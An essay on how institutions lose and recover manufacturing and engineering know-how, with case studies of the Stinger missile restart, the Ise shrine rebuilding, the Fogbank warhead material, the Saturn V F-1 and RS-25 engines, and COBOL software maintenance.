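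The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, had a similar gap when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States sent Ukraine large numbers from its stocks, but the Pentagon had not bought new ones for about eighteen years, and foreign customers had ordered only enough to keep a small production line running intermittently. Greg Hayes, then chief executive of the manufacturer's parent company, told investors that April that some components were no longer sold and engineers would have to redesign part of the electronics. The US Army ordered about 1,300 missiles in May 2022. A year later, Wes Kremer, who ran the missile business, told Defense One that the company had taken old test equipment out of storage and brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new employees how to build the missile.

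The Army did not expect delivery of that order until 2026. In July 2024 NATO's purchasing agency added an order worth nearly $700 million, which should give the line more steady work than it has had for decades. The drawings and enough of the people were still available. The delay came from dealing with obsolete parts, equipping a factory and training its staff, which would have taken time even if nobody had forgotten anything.

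Polaroid film is a civilian case with a better starting position. When the last plant, in the Netherlands, was about to close in 2008, the Austrian entrepreneur Florian Kaps took it over, keeping the original machines and some of the experienced staff. Hidalgo reports that it still took the new company years to make good colour film.

Hidalgo also counts the end of the Space Shuttle as a loss of this kind. After the last flight in 2011, the United States relied on Russian capsules for nearly a decade, and a 2019 audit found that the replacements it was paying SpaceX and Boeing to develop were about two years behind schedule. This is weaker evidence, because both companies were designing new spacecraft, which are often late whoever builds them.

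Some restarts go well. Lockheed twice moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft to a different plant. Benkard says in a note that the first move, in the middle of a production run, was disastrous, while the second, between runs, had very little effect. Benkard doesn't explain the difference, but planning may be part of the reason. A list of famous failures probably makes restarting look harder than it usually is, because people seldom write about a factory that stopped for two years and then resumed production without trouble.

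### The shrine at Ise

At the Shinto shrine at Ise, in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main buildings and the bridge that leads to them about every twenty years, before they need to. They last did so in 2013. They rebuild mainly for religious reasons, as an expression of the belief in keeping sacred things fresh. But according to a Wikipedia account that kingcnut quotes, the rebuilding is also a way of passing building techniques from one generation to the next.

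The rebuilding works, although by the shipyard calculation, even at 96% retention a month, twenty years without building would leave less than a hundredth of one percent of the original experience. It works because the interval is shorter than a career. A carpenter who first helps at 25 can take charge at 45 and advise at 65, so each new generation works beside people who have done it before. The preparations also take about eight years, which shortens the idle period considerably, and the carpenters can presumably practise many of the same skills on other wooden buildings.

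Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding at Ise for more than a century in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and nobody can be sure that the builders who resumed it did everything as their predecessors had. Ise's supporters also value the old method for its own sake and don't expect a cheaper one to replace it, an advantage few institutions could copy. Still, an organisation planning its own periodic rebuild can learn from Ise to set the interval by how long people stay in the job. If engineers leave after five years on average and a full rehearsal takes place every twenty, almost nobody at one rehearsal will have taken part in the last.

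### Four ways to keep a capability

An institution with too little work for a capability can keep some production continuous, rehearse the capability at intervals, put the plant on stand-by, or stop and plan for a restart. These options differ in cost and in which parts of the know-how survive.

| | Cost | What it preserves | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous low-rate work | High every year, partly offset by useful output | Skilled people, habits, tools and some suppliers | Speed, and skills that the routine work doesn't use |
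| Periodic exercises | Moderate, in bursts | The ability to do the whole job, including rare steps | Fluency between exercises; people, if the interval is too long |
| Stand-by | Moderate every year, with no output | Buildings, machines and perhaps a few caretakers | Most of the people and their habits |
| Planned restart | Low now, potentially very high later | Records, samples and a list of former staff | People, suppliers and time |

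Continuing production at a low rate eventually stops the loss of experience. Consider a line where labour per unit falls 20% with each doubling of experience, and 96% of experience is retained each month. If its output drops to a tenth of normal, its experience eventually settles at a tenth of the former level. Each unit then takes about twice as much labour, so the line uses roughly a fifth of its old labour to make a tenth of its old output. If production stops altogether, experience falls to the same level in less than five years and keeps falling.

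Building slowly to keep a capability in use is expensive per unit and will look like waste in the accounts. Benkard calculated that if Lockheed had built only one model of the L-1011 at 40 a year, each would have taken 13% less labour on average than at 20 a year. It is therefore cheaper to build a fixed number of aircraft quickly and finish early. A buyer who minimises the cost of each order will tend to leave long gaps between orders, and such gaps made work on the Astute and the Stinger so hard to resume. Hidalgo argues that a country should never entirely stop building metros, power plants or aircraft. That may be right for some of them, but Hidalgo gives no figures for the cost, and no country can afford to keep building everything it might one day want.

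By the formula, exercises preserve no more experience than low-rate work. A line that makes a single month's normal output once a year holds between 7% and 10% of its usual experience, about the same as if it had spread that output over the year. The advantage of exercises is that the organiser can choose what people practise. Routine work may never involve a cold start, a rare fault or the failure of a main supplier, while an exercise can include all three. Los Alamos does something similar by requiring glovebox workers to requalify every two years. An exercise that skips the difficult steps to save money loses this advantage and may make people overconfident.

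Keeping machines on stand-by does not preserve people's ability to use them, though it is attractive because an inspector can see that the machines are in place and in working order. In the late eighteenth century Moses Brown, an American textile manufacturer, owned a spinning machine that two Scotsmen had built after seeing the English originals. As kingcnut retells the story from Hidalgo's book, the machine had faults and the people who had it did not know how to run it. Production began properly only after Samuel Slater, who had worked with such machines in England, arrived and fixed it. Stand-by is also expensive. The American nuclear weapons programme spent $24 million keeping one plant in that condition.

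Stand-by is much more useful if the organisation also keeps a few of the right people. The strikes at Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas suggest that a core of supervisors who can do the work themselves will preserve a good deal of the capability, at least for some months. Benkard suggests that a company might do well to avoid layoffs even when it has too little work for people, or else to arrange to get them back. Neither measure will help for long if the core has nothing to practise on.

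A planned restart is reasonable when the need is unlikely, when there would be time to prepare, or when someone else still does the work and would help. Sometimes it is better to give up a capability permanently. Hidalgo gives the example of IBM, which developed its personal computer with a team of twelve in Florida, well away from headquarters. The company's habits and know-how from building mainframes would probably have got in the team's way.

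Institutions that stop using a capability and expect to restart it later often don't plan the restart. A plan would at least record which suppliers have closed, which tools are in storage and which former employees are willing to return, and somebody would have to keep it up to date. It would also need an expiry date, because former employees grow old. People in their seventies were able to teach new staff on the Stinger line, but few of them could have helped if the orders had come fifteen years later.

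## Remaking a material after its makers had left: Fogbank

The American nuclear weapons programme had lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads, but it began planning a restart in good time. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the warheads, knew about the problem and had about seven years to relearn how to make the material. The first refurbished warhead was still a year late. The fullest public account of what went wrong is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

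### What was left in 2000

Until the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, it replaced old warheads with new designs. Afterwards it refurbished its existing warheads to last another 20 or 30 years, so it might need a material again long after original production had ended.

Nobody seems to have planned for having to make Fogbank again. The government made it in the 1980s, then decided in the early 1990s to stop production and dismantle the plant. According to an NNSA statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), this was before anyone envisaged refurbishing the W76, the submarine-launched warhead that would need more of it. Closing the plant was probably reasonable given what people knew at the time, but it is harder to defend closing it without a good description of how it worked.

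According to GAO, the programme had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. All that remained of the plant was a pilot line with a few machines, which had made small quantities for tests. When the W76 programme began in 2000, NNSA already listed Fogbank as one of the highest risks.

### The recovery plan

NNSA judged that two years of trial production would be enough to relearn the process. Its plan had three parts:

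1. Build a new plant early enough to leave those two years before full production.
2. Practise on the pilot line while the new plant was going up.
3. Consider developing a substitute that would be easier to make.

The plan looked good because its parts were backups for one another, but all of them failed. If the plant opened late, the staff would already have learned a lot on the pilot line, and if they never managed to make Fogbank, the warhead could use a substitute.

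The new plant was at Y-12, a weapons site in Tennessee, and NNSA wanted it running by March 2005. The schedule worked backwards from that date and left no allowance for delay. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify the staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about how to apply the safety guidelines. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to meet stricter ones, which meant installing equipment that could withstand storms and earthquakes. The plant opened about a year late, leaving half the planned time to relearn the process.

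The manager of the W76 programme could do little about this. GAO had warned about unclear responsibility for years. Its *Nuclear Weapons* (2000) cited several studies that had found unclear lines of authority in the office that ran the refurbishments, and its *Nuclear Weapons* of July 2003 reported that no one person had been accountable for the first warhead refurbished, the W87. NNSA responded by giving each warhead a manager. But Y-12 managed the construction of the Fogbank plant and answered to a site office outside the W76 manager's authority. When the plant missed its opening date, the manager took the problem to headquarters, which left it unresolved.

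Staff used the pilot line from 2000 to 2003, when the money ran out because NNSA had moved it to refurbishments it considered more urgent. One of these was the W87, which was already about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, partly because neglected plants had been hard to restart. That trouble had helped use up the money for preparing to restart Fogbank production. NNSA paid for more pilot work in 2004, when it could see that the new plant would be late. What the staff learned improved the product's quality, but they did less pilot work than NNSA had originally planned.

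NNSA considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea. Two of its reasons were sound. Computer models could not yet show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly as Fogbank did, and the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because it had been through nuclear tests. The third reason was that NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

NNSA's own report on the lessons of the W87 warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a mistake when resources are tight. The assumption is tempting because an institution keeps its name and buildings while its staff changes. By 2000, almost none of the people who had made Fogbank were still there, so the two uses of "we" referred to different groups. The warning may have come too late for the decision in 2000, but NNSA did not return to the substitute until 2007.

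### A year late

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found that the final batches of Fogbank had problems. It launched an effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and production plants. It also started work on a substitute, now that computer models had improved. Code Blue did not produce usable material in time.

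| | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New plant starts work | March 2005 | About a year late |
| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts replacing warheads on submarines | April 2008 | Put back to April 2009 |

The Navy apparently had to wait even longer. In early June 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, relayed a Los Angeles Times report that no refurbished warheads had arrived. In August, NNSA maintained that Fogbank was not delaying deliveries.

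GAO put the cost of the Fogbank trouble at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on stand-by during fiscal year 2008, and part of it paid to maintain the technicians' skills.

Less than a third of the money therefore went on relearning how to make Fogbank, and the largest share went on keeping another plant waiting. The full cost of letting a capability lapse is probably higher than the cost of recovering it, because other work may depend on that capability.

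The $69 million overrun also excludes some consequences of the delay. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited for the new ones. NNSA promised to make up the lost time by producing more warheads a year than planned, but its production officials said they might need extra resources to do so. The overrun was only a little over 2% of the roughly $2.9 billion that NNSA expected in 2008 to spend on the whole W76 programme, so the lost year probably mattered more than the money.

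NNSA did not use the substitute. In August 2009 the agency was still working to certify it, as a precaution and because it had already paid for the development, but planned to go on using Fogbank. The $23 million was not necessarily wasted, because NNSA had started the work when it could not make usable Fogbank and had no other material ready. If it had started in 2000, it would have known much sooner whether it had an alternative, and GAO suggests that the results might have reassured the Navy.

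### How long it took to relearn

NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009). The new plant had opened around spring 2006, so relearning the process there took roughly two years, as NNSA had expected.

If the plant had opened on time and work had then gone at the same pace, usable Fogbank would have arrived in about the spring of 2007, in time for the first warhead that September. GAO also notes that the delay in opening the plant matched the delay to the programme almost exactly. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the late plant caused the late warhead, because the staff had the help of Code Blue for much of the second year and might have needed longer without it.

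Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the W76's nuclear design, published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The article explains that the old process had depended on something its makers never recorded because they did not know it mattered.

GAO's explanation, that the programme had kept few records and lost its experts, is therefore incomplete. Fuller records would surely have saved time, but the original makers had no reason to write down something that nobody thought important. They had the know-how, since they produced material that went into warheads, but part of it was tacit.

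The staff of 2007 could tell when a batch was bad, which gave them something to work towards while they looked for the cause. If the institution had also forgotten how to judge the result, it might have accepted the bad material and discovered the fault much later, or never.

### Lost knowledge or poor management

People disagreed about the cause partly because they disagreed about what the country should do next. If the weapons programme had lost its expertise, it would seem to need new staff and plants, and perhaps new warheads that were easier to maintain, but if it had only managed a difficult job badly, it could do better with what it had. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* recalls that the loss of Fogbank had been used to argue that refurbishment could not work in the long run and that a replacement warhead should therefore be designed. NukeWatch, which favours disarmament, took the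 successful restart as evidence that the existing programmes were more than sufficient.

The newspapers mostly blamed lost expertise. Ralph Vartabedian wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the delay appeared to confirm fears that retiring scientists and engineers were taking detailed knowledge with them. Walter Pincus of the Washington Post thought the delay exposed the lack of a trained workforce and modern facilities.

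The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied to Vartabedian in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), a title that quotes another critic of the agency. It argued that GAO's findings showed terrible management at NNSA but not a lack of technical expertise. As evidence, it quoted GAO's finding that NNSA might have avoided the delays and extra costs if it had carried out its plan effectively.

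However, the Center cut sentences from the middle of the quotation, including one in which GAO says NNSA recognised that it "lacked the knowledge, expertise, and facilities to manufacture Fogbank". The Center was right that GAO put most of the blame on management, but wrong to suggest that GAO had found no lack of expertise. Two months later, replying to Pincus, the Center made the more defensible claim that poor planning and incompetent management had "as much, if not more" to do with the trouble.

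GAO's emphasis on management failures should also be discounted somewhat, because Congress had asked it how effectively NNSA and the Defense Department were managing the refurbishments. Its investigators were looking for such failures and found many, but investigators studying the workforce's skills might have explained the same events differently.

In its August 2009 statement, NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it, and described its difficulties as those expected in setting up production of any complex material. It conceded, however, that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The denial is hard to reconcile with GAO's findings or with the title of Los Alamos's article. NNSA could be right in the narrow sense that it still had whatever instructions its predecessors had written, but an institution that cannot yet produce usable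 material from its recipe has lost the know-how.

The two explanations also overlap, because some of the bad management came from a lack of experience. According to GAO, Y-12 was more likely to have problems with construction and safety rules because it had not built a manufacturing facility in 30 years. The site may therefore have been relearning how to open a plant as well as how to make Fogbank. On the customer's side, the Air Force officer who was supposed to review the refurbishment of the B61 bomb lacked the expertise to do it.

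Other failures had little to do with lost knowledge. Without consulting retired chemists, NNSA could have foreseen that a schedule with no slack was likely to slip, and that staff would learn less on the pilot line if the agency stopped paying for the work. In its reply to GAO, NNSA admitted that its funding priorities had kept it from fully carrying out the risk-reduction plan for one weapon, which it did not name.

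Lost know-how best explains why NNSA needed about two years of trial production, and poor management why it didn't have that time before the first warhead was due. It is less clear whether more pilot work would have made up for the late plant. The useful results from 2004 suggest that it might have helped, but a small line may not reveal every problem of full production, and GAO does not claim that it would have revealed this one.

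### Avoiding the need to relearn

NNSA avoided a similar difficulty with the B61 without relearning anything. It had planned to reuse a material that it no longer made, but tests showed that the material did not work under certain conditions. NNSA then tried and failed to develop a better one, which added $11 million to the programme's costs.

The tests followed military requirements set in the 1960s, which covered some conditions in which the military no longer used the bomb. Once the military changed the requirement, the old material was good enough. NNSA still could not make more, but it could take the material from other B61s it was dismantling. A large cut in the number of bombs to refurbish also helped.

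This was partly luck, and an institution can't count on having surplus equipment to take apart. But it would have been easy to ask at the start whether anyone still needed the requirement. Under NNSA's own procedures, the review should have taken place in 2001 and 2002. The responsible military command did not tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary until two years later, and took another two years to change it.

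### What NNSA changed afterwards

GAO made nine recommendations in 2009, six to NNSA and three to the Defense Department, and has since closed seven as implemented. One of these seven asked NNSA to budget money for dealing with a programme's highest risks, which might have protected the work on the pilot line. Another asked it to schedule new plants around the needs of the warhead programmes that depend on them. For a later warhead, the W87-1, the managers of two major components signed agreements with the warhead's manager and must report progress every quarter. GAO says these agreements don't guarantee delivery on time, but they make problems visible sooner.

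GAO closed the other two recommendations as not implemented. They called for realistic schedules with time for unexpected technical problems, and for better coordination between the people building new plants and the people waiting for the plants' products. GAO cited its own reports from 2018 to 2021 as evidence that unrealistic schedules and poor coordination had continued in other weapons programmes. By then NNSA had finished refurbishing the W76, more than a decade after it learned to make Fogbank again.

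## Rebuilding from drawings and surviving hardware: the Saturn V's F-1 engine

The plans of the Saturn V moon rocket survive, despite a popular legend that NASA lost or deliberately destroyed them and so could never build another. In 2000 NASA said that it had the blueprints on microfilm at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and that a federal archive in Georgia held 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents, according to Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017).

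The surviving records have gaps. The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* reports that none of the five archives visited for it held anything close to a complete set of Saturn V blueprints, and that a complete set never existed. Contractors wrote much of the technical documentation, kept it at their own plants, and could throw it away when a contract ended unless the contract forbade it. The special tools for building the rocket were scrapped decades ago. In an April 2013 Ars Technica report on NASA's later work on the rocket's engines, Lee Hutchinson wrote that every scrap of documentation from the Apollo programme was still on file, which seems to be an exaggeration.

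The F-1, five of which powered the rocket's first stage, is better documented than most of the Saturn V. Its manufacturer, Rocketdyne, compiled twenty volumes on how to make it. It also interviewed the people who had designed and built the engine, and recorded their accounts of which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. The makers of Fogbank left far fewer records.

In 1992 Rocketdyne studied what it would take to make the engine again. It found 248 current employees with F-1 experience and 76 retired ones who were available to help. It estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million and that each engine would then cost $15 million, if NASA bought at least 40. A paper from the same year added that suppliers still existed for all the major parts, according to a summary by the historian David Portree that Gary (2003) quoted on a mailing list. The estimates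 came partly from the company that would have done the work, and they were never tested because NASA did not place an order.

By 2000, Paul Shawcross of NASA's inspector general's office saw no point in even considering a new Saturn V. In a comment quoted in *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?*, he said the real problem was the "hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more". This doesn't necessarily contradict the paper, which covered only the major parts of one engine.

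### What the drawings leave out

Workers built each F-1 by hand, and each has quirks that nobody documented. Nick Case and Erin Betts, two young engineers who took one apart at Marshall, were struck by the welding. Case thought a single weld might have taken a day, and the engine had thousands of them.

They also noticed how much imperfection the makers had tolerated. The injector, a metal plate that sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber, has hundreds of hand-drilled holes. Beside one of them, Case could see where the worker had started drilling in the wrong place before moving over and finishing the hole correctly. NASA would have flown the engine like that. Betts thought an engineer today might throw such parts away, and that the makers could keep them because they understood which faults mattered. The British laboratory lacked this kind of knowledge when it lost months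 trying to machine its laser electrodes too exactly.

Even the engine's designers did not fully understand some of its features. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant rotated faster and faster until the thrust oscillated violently enough to destroy the engine. The designers solved this by attaching baffles (short metal barriers) to the face of the injector. They found the arrangement by trial and error and never knew whether it was the best one. The baffles also take up space that could hold more injector holes, so the engine loses some power.

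A drawing that shows where the baffles go is enough for someone making an exact copy, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to remove a baffle to gain power. Unlike the welders' skill, which was tacit knowledge, a full understanding of the baffles had never existed, so no retired designer could have supplied the missing explanation.

### Taking apart engine F-6090

NASA returned to the F-1 because it was considering liquid-fuelled boosters for later versions of the Space Launch System (SLS), the large rocket it was developing for new missions to the Moon. Nobody at Marshall had worked on a kerosene engine close to the F-1's size. Most American specialists knew engines that burn hydrogen, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013).

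Case, Betts and a more senior engineer, R. H. Coates, proposed to learn by taking an engine apart. They chose F-6090, which dated from December 1968 and was meant for Apollo 19, which NASA cancelled. The engine had been in storage for decades but was in excellent condition apart from some rainwater damage.

A company called Shape Fidelity first scanned the outside of the engine. Its equipment projects stripes onto a surface while two cameras record how the stripes fall, and software works out the shape. Technicians stuck small dots all over it by hand so that the software could fit the separate images together.

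The engineers needed this scan to design new tools, because the special tools required to open the engine safely had disappeared long ago. One bolt in the turbopump needed its own adapter, which they 3D-printed from metal powder in less than half a day.

They then took the engine apart and scanned every piece. The dots let the software record how the pieces fitted together as well as their shapes. The resulting computer model of the entire engine was accurate enough to show soot that a test firing had left on the turbine blades in the 1960s. The model shows the engine as its makers built it, which drawings do not reliably show when workers made their own adjustments.

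### Firing the gas generator of F-6049

The team also wanted to see part of an F-1 in operation. Firing a whole engine at Marshall was impractical because NASA had converted the old test facilities to other uses, and the noise would probably have blown out windows all over Huntsville, which had grown up nearby.

The engineers settled on the gas generator, a small rocket engine inside the large one. Its exhaust drives the turbopump that forces propellant into the main combustion chamber. The generator produces about 31,000 pounds of thrust, roughly a fiftieth of the whole engine's thrust. The engineers took one from F-6049, which had been on display at the Smithsonian and was even better preserved than F-6090.

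The metal had lasted, but all the seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted. Plastics had changed considerably since the 1960s, so the team had to do a lot of chemistry to make working replacements.

NASA fired the gas generator 11 times, for 5 to 30 seconds each time. Some of Rocketdyne's original F-1 engineers advised on the work. They would not have been available to help for much longer, since an engineer who was 30 when the F-1 first flew in 1967 would have been about 76 in 2013. Rocketdyne and Dynetics, an engineering company in Huntsville, then ran ten more tests in February and March 2013. *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* (Crocker, 2017) reports that the gas generator performed as it had in the 1960s.

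The work at Marshall recovered the engine's geometry and produced new performance data, including measurements nobody had taken in the 1960s. It also gave young engineers experience with a large kerosene engine. In *Burning thunder*, Day describes NASA's study of the F-1 as largely a training effort, and the training seems to have gone very well.

This work was only a small step towards making F-1s again. The team did not set up a production line or fire a complete engine. It also did not relearn the welders' skill, because it studied old welds rather than making new ones. The firings gave little evidence that a new F-1 would be stable, since the problem that destroyed the early engines arose in the main combustion chamber, which the firings did not include.

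### The F-1B

Dynetics and Rocketdyne hoped to sell NASA a new SLS booster powered by two F-1Bs, a revised version of the F-1. In October 2012 NASA gave the Dynetics team a 30-month contract worth $73.3 million to reduce the risks of developing the booster.

The F-1B would have worked in much the same way as the F-1, but the companies intended to make it very differently. They planned to replace 5,600 parts in the combustion chamber and nozzle with 40, which would have removed most of the hand welding. They also planned to have a computer control the start-up, whereas in the F-1 each step of the sequence set off the next.

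| Part | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gas generator | Fire the original, then fire it with a 3D-printed injector | Both tests succeeded |
| Turbopump | Overhaul an old one with new parts | Engineers dismantled and modelled it and cast several new parts |
| Gas generator and turbopump together | Fire them as a unit | NASA dropped the test |
| Main combustion chamber | Build one by the new method | The team designed it but did not build it |
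| Complete engine | No test planned | None |

The printed injector is the best evidence that the approach could have worked. Printing its core saved months of machining. *Dynetics and Aerojet Rocketdyne Team Performs Successful Gas Generator Test* (Space Foundation, 2015) reports that the injector, at 30,000 pounds of thrust, was among the most powerful printed parts anyone had tested. In the September 2015 firings, its performance matched the original's very closely. The engineers could compare the two because they had fired the original on the same stand two years before, with modern instruments.

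According to Crocker, who worked for Dynetics, work on the F-1B stopped for lack of money. A couple of years into the contract, NASA had less to spend on the booster work and gave the F-1B a lower priority. In early 2014, NASA added work on a different type of kerosene engine, which might also have replaced the Russian engine on the American Atlas V rocket. The SLS flew with solid-fuel boosters, and by 2023 NASA was developing a solid-fuel successor to them. So nobody knows whether the companies could have built a complete F-1B, or at what price.

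### Restarting the RS-25

NASA did restart production of the RS-25, the Space Shuttle's main engine. The RS-25 had a great advantage over the F-1, because the Shuttle had flown until 2011 and 16 usable engines were left. But each SLS flight discards four, so in November 2015 NASA hired Rocketdyne, by then called Aerojet Rocketdyne, to make more.

Restarting this production line was very expensive. Several years before the Shuttle retired, an article in The Space Review expressed doubt that the restart would be a major cost, because refurbishing old engines used many of the same people and facilities. *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023), an audit by the agency's inspector general, lists $799 million, before the contractor's fee, for restarting the line and its supply chain and for redesigning and recertifying the engine. By October 2022 the contract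 was 17 months behind schedule and had overrun by $102 million. Its total value had also risen from $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion, but about three-quarters of that increase paid for 18 extra engines.

Even the engines left over from the Shuttle needed new parts. The controller, the computer that runs the engine, was obsolete, and many of its components were no longer sold. The contractor expected to adapt a controller from the J-2X, a revival of the engine in the Saturn V's upper stages, but had to design a new one. When the contract for adapting the 16 old engines ended in September 2020, only five were finished. The work had cost $581 million, $238 million more than NASA first estimated.

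NASA expects the new engines to cost $70.5 million each to manufacture from the seventh onwards, against $104.5 million for a Shuttle-era engine. The inspector general objected that this comparison leaves out $2.3 billion of other spending under the contract, including the restart and the first six engines. Shuttle engines were also reusable, and some flew ten or more times. The whole contract works out to about $150 million for each of its 24 new engines. That figure is closer to what NASA is paying, but it is not directly comparable with the Shuttle-era figure, which covers manufacturing alone. A later audit, NASA OIG's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract*, judged that the savings from more efficient RS-25 manufacturing were not significant.

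The restart has produced working engines. L3Harris (2025), then the manufacturer, announced that a new engine ran for 500 seconds in June 2025 at up to 111% of its rated thrust. The Shuttle had used 104.5%, according to SpaceNews. The company had redesigned the nozzle, the hardest part to make, to make it easier to produce, but L3Harris (2024) acknowledged that its staff still had to learn the new methods while building the first few. The new engines are for Artemis V, the fifth mission of NASA's Moon programme, and later flights. Technicians began fitting four of the old engines to the Artemis III rocket in August 2026, according to NASA's *Historic Engines Take Their Place on Artemis III* (2026). Black (2026) reports in *NASA Conducts Latest RS-25 Engine Test in Support of Future Artemis Missions* that engine tests for future missions continued in November.

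Aviation Week's *Rocketdyne Officially Reborn As New Company* (2026) reports that Rocketdyne, which has changed hands repeatedly, became an independent company again in August 2026. After each change of ownership, a customer that relies on a contractor's know-how should check who has the records and whether the experienced people have stayed.

### Reproducing the original or redesigning it

An institution that has lost the ability to make something can try to repeat the old method or look for a new way to meet the same requirement. For the F-1, redesign was clearly the better choice. The old method depended on thousands of hours of skilled welding, and the welders had gone. Relearning their skill would have taken years, and the engine would still have been slow and expensive to build.

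Sometimes an exact copy is ruled out because an old material is no longer acceptable. The 1992 plan for the F-1 would have replaced the engine's asbestos, and NASA had to replace the asbestos in the insulation of the Shuttle's solid boosters when it adapted them for the SLS. The change to the booster insulation took two years and hundreds of tests, and led to $365 million in cost overruns.

Redesign is safest when people can test the result thoroughly. Engineers can fire a rocket engine on the ground as often as they can afford to and compare it with the original, but nobody could test a warhead containing a substitute for Fogbank this way.

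The designers also need to know the requirements. The inspector general found that the contractor's early plans for the RS-25 controller rested on an incomplete understanding of what it had to do, and blamed this for some of the delay and extra cost. An old component may also do something useful that nobody listed as a requirement. If a feature works but nobody can fully explain it, as with the F-1's baffles, it is sensible to copy it first. Coates wanted to remove a baffle in a computer model to see how the combustion would change, because a mistake there would cost much less than one in a real engine.

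Some of a machine's reliability record also stops applying when the machine is redesigned. All 65 F-1s that flew worked without failure, and Dynetics cited this in support of its booster. But much of that evidence came from engines with welded combustion chambers, and the F-1B would have had a new kind of chamber that needed its own record.

NASA officials told the inspector general that adapting the RS-25 was still less work than developing a completely new engine. They may be right, but adapting an old design can be expensive. NASA spent $1.4 billion developing the J-2X for the Ares I rocket, whose programme the government cancelled in 2010.

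An institution should keep some of the original hardware, whichever course it expects to take. F-6090 supplied the shapes of parts and tools, and F-6049 supplied a standard for judging a new injector. Neither engine was in storage for that purpose, and a museum display is not a reliable preservation plan. An institution retiring a machine could deliberately keep a complete example, along with its special tools and the results of its last tests.

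## Maintaining software whose authors have gone: COBOL

The engineers who took apart the F-1 had to find out where the engine differed from its drawings. People who maintain old software mostly don't have this problem, because a program's source code determines what the computer does. Many institutions still have the full source code of programs that their staff wrote in the 1960s and 1970s, and run those programs every day, but are often afraid to change them.

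Many of these programs are in COBOL, the Common Business-Oriented Language. *Built to Last* (Hicks, 2020) traces COBOL to 1959, when Mary Hawes of the equipment manufacturer Burroughs called for a shared language for accounting and similar work. It had to run on any manufacturer's machine, and its designers chose English words so that managers could read it too. In Hicks's example, the line "MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE GIVING SOCIAL-SECUR ROUNDED" calculates a social security payment to the nearest cent. By 1970 COBOL was the most widely used programming language in the world.

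A great deal of COBOL is still running. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) cites 343 million lines at the Bank of New York Mellon in 2012 and about 60 million at the US Social Security Administration in 2014. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) gives an estimate that COBOL handles 95% of ATM transactions in the United States.

### Reading the code and knowing the reasons

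People can clearly still learn COBOL, although the trouble with it is usually described as a shortage of programmers. Anthropic says only a handful of universities still teach it, but Hicks points out that many American community colleges do. Hicks also notes that most members of a Facebook group for COBOL programmers were between 25 and 35, though this is weak evidence about the workforce. Pam Foltz, a retired programmer, told Hicks that almost anyone with a decent grasp of programming could open a decades-old COBOL system and understand how it worked.

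It is harder to find out why the code works that way. A reader can see that the line above rounds to the nearest cent, but not whether a law requires this, an accountant once asked for it, or the programmer thought it looked tidy. O'Reilly's *On COBOL* likewise says the problem goes beyond a lack of programmers fluent in an unpopular language.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had explained the difficulty decades earlier, in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

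Programmers who have the theory of a program know which part of the world each piece of it deals with and why each piece is as it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so where a change belongs. Naur thought nobody could reduce this resemblance to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces. This is close to Polanyi's view of tacit knowledge.

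Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated text, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the first group. It still proposed several major changes that would have spoiled the design and made no use of facilities described at length in the documentation. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made the structure useless.

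The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The maker's own fault-finders had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on the annotated program text and what they already knew, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Customers' programmers had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

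Naur knew both cases at first or second hand. The readers were competent and the documents were good, so an institution with thinner records and no surviving authors should expect to do worse, although two cases can't show that documentation always fails.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the death only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur held that a new team cannot rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and that it should discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

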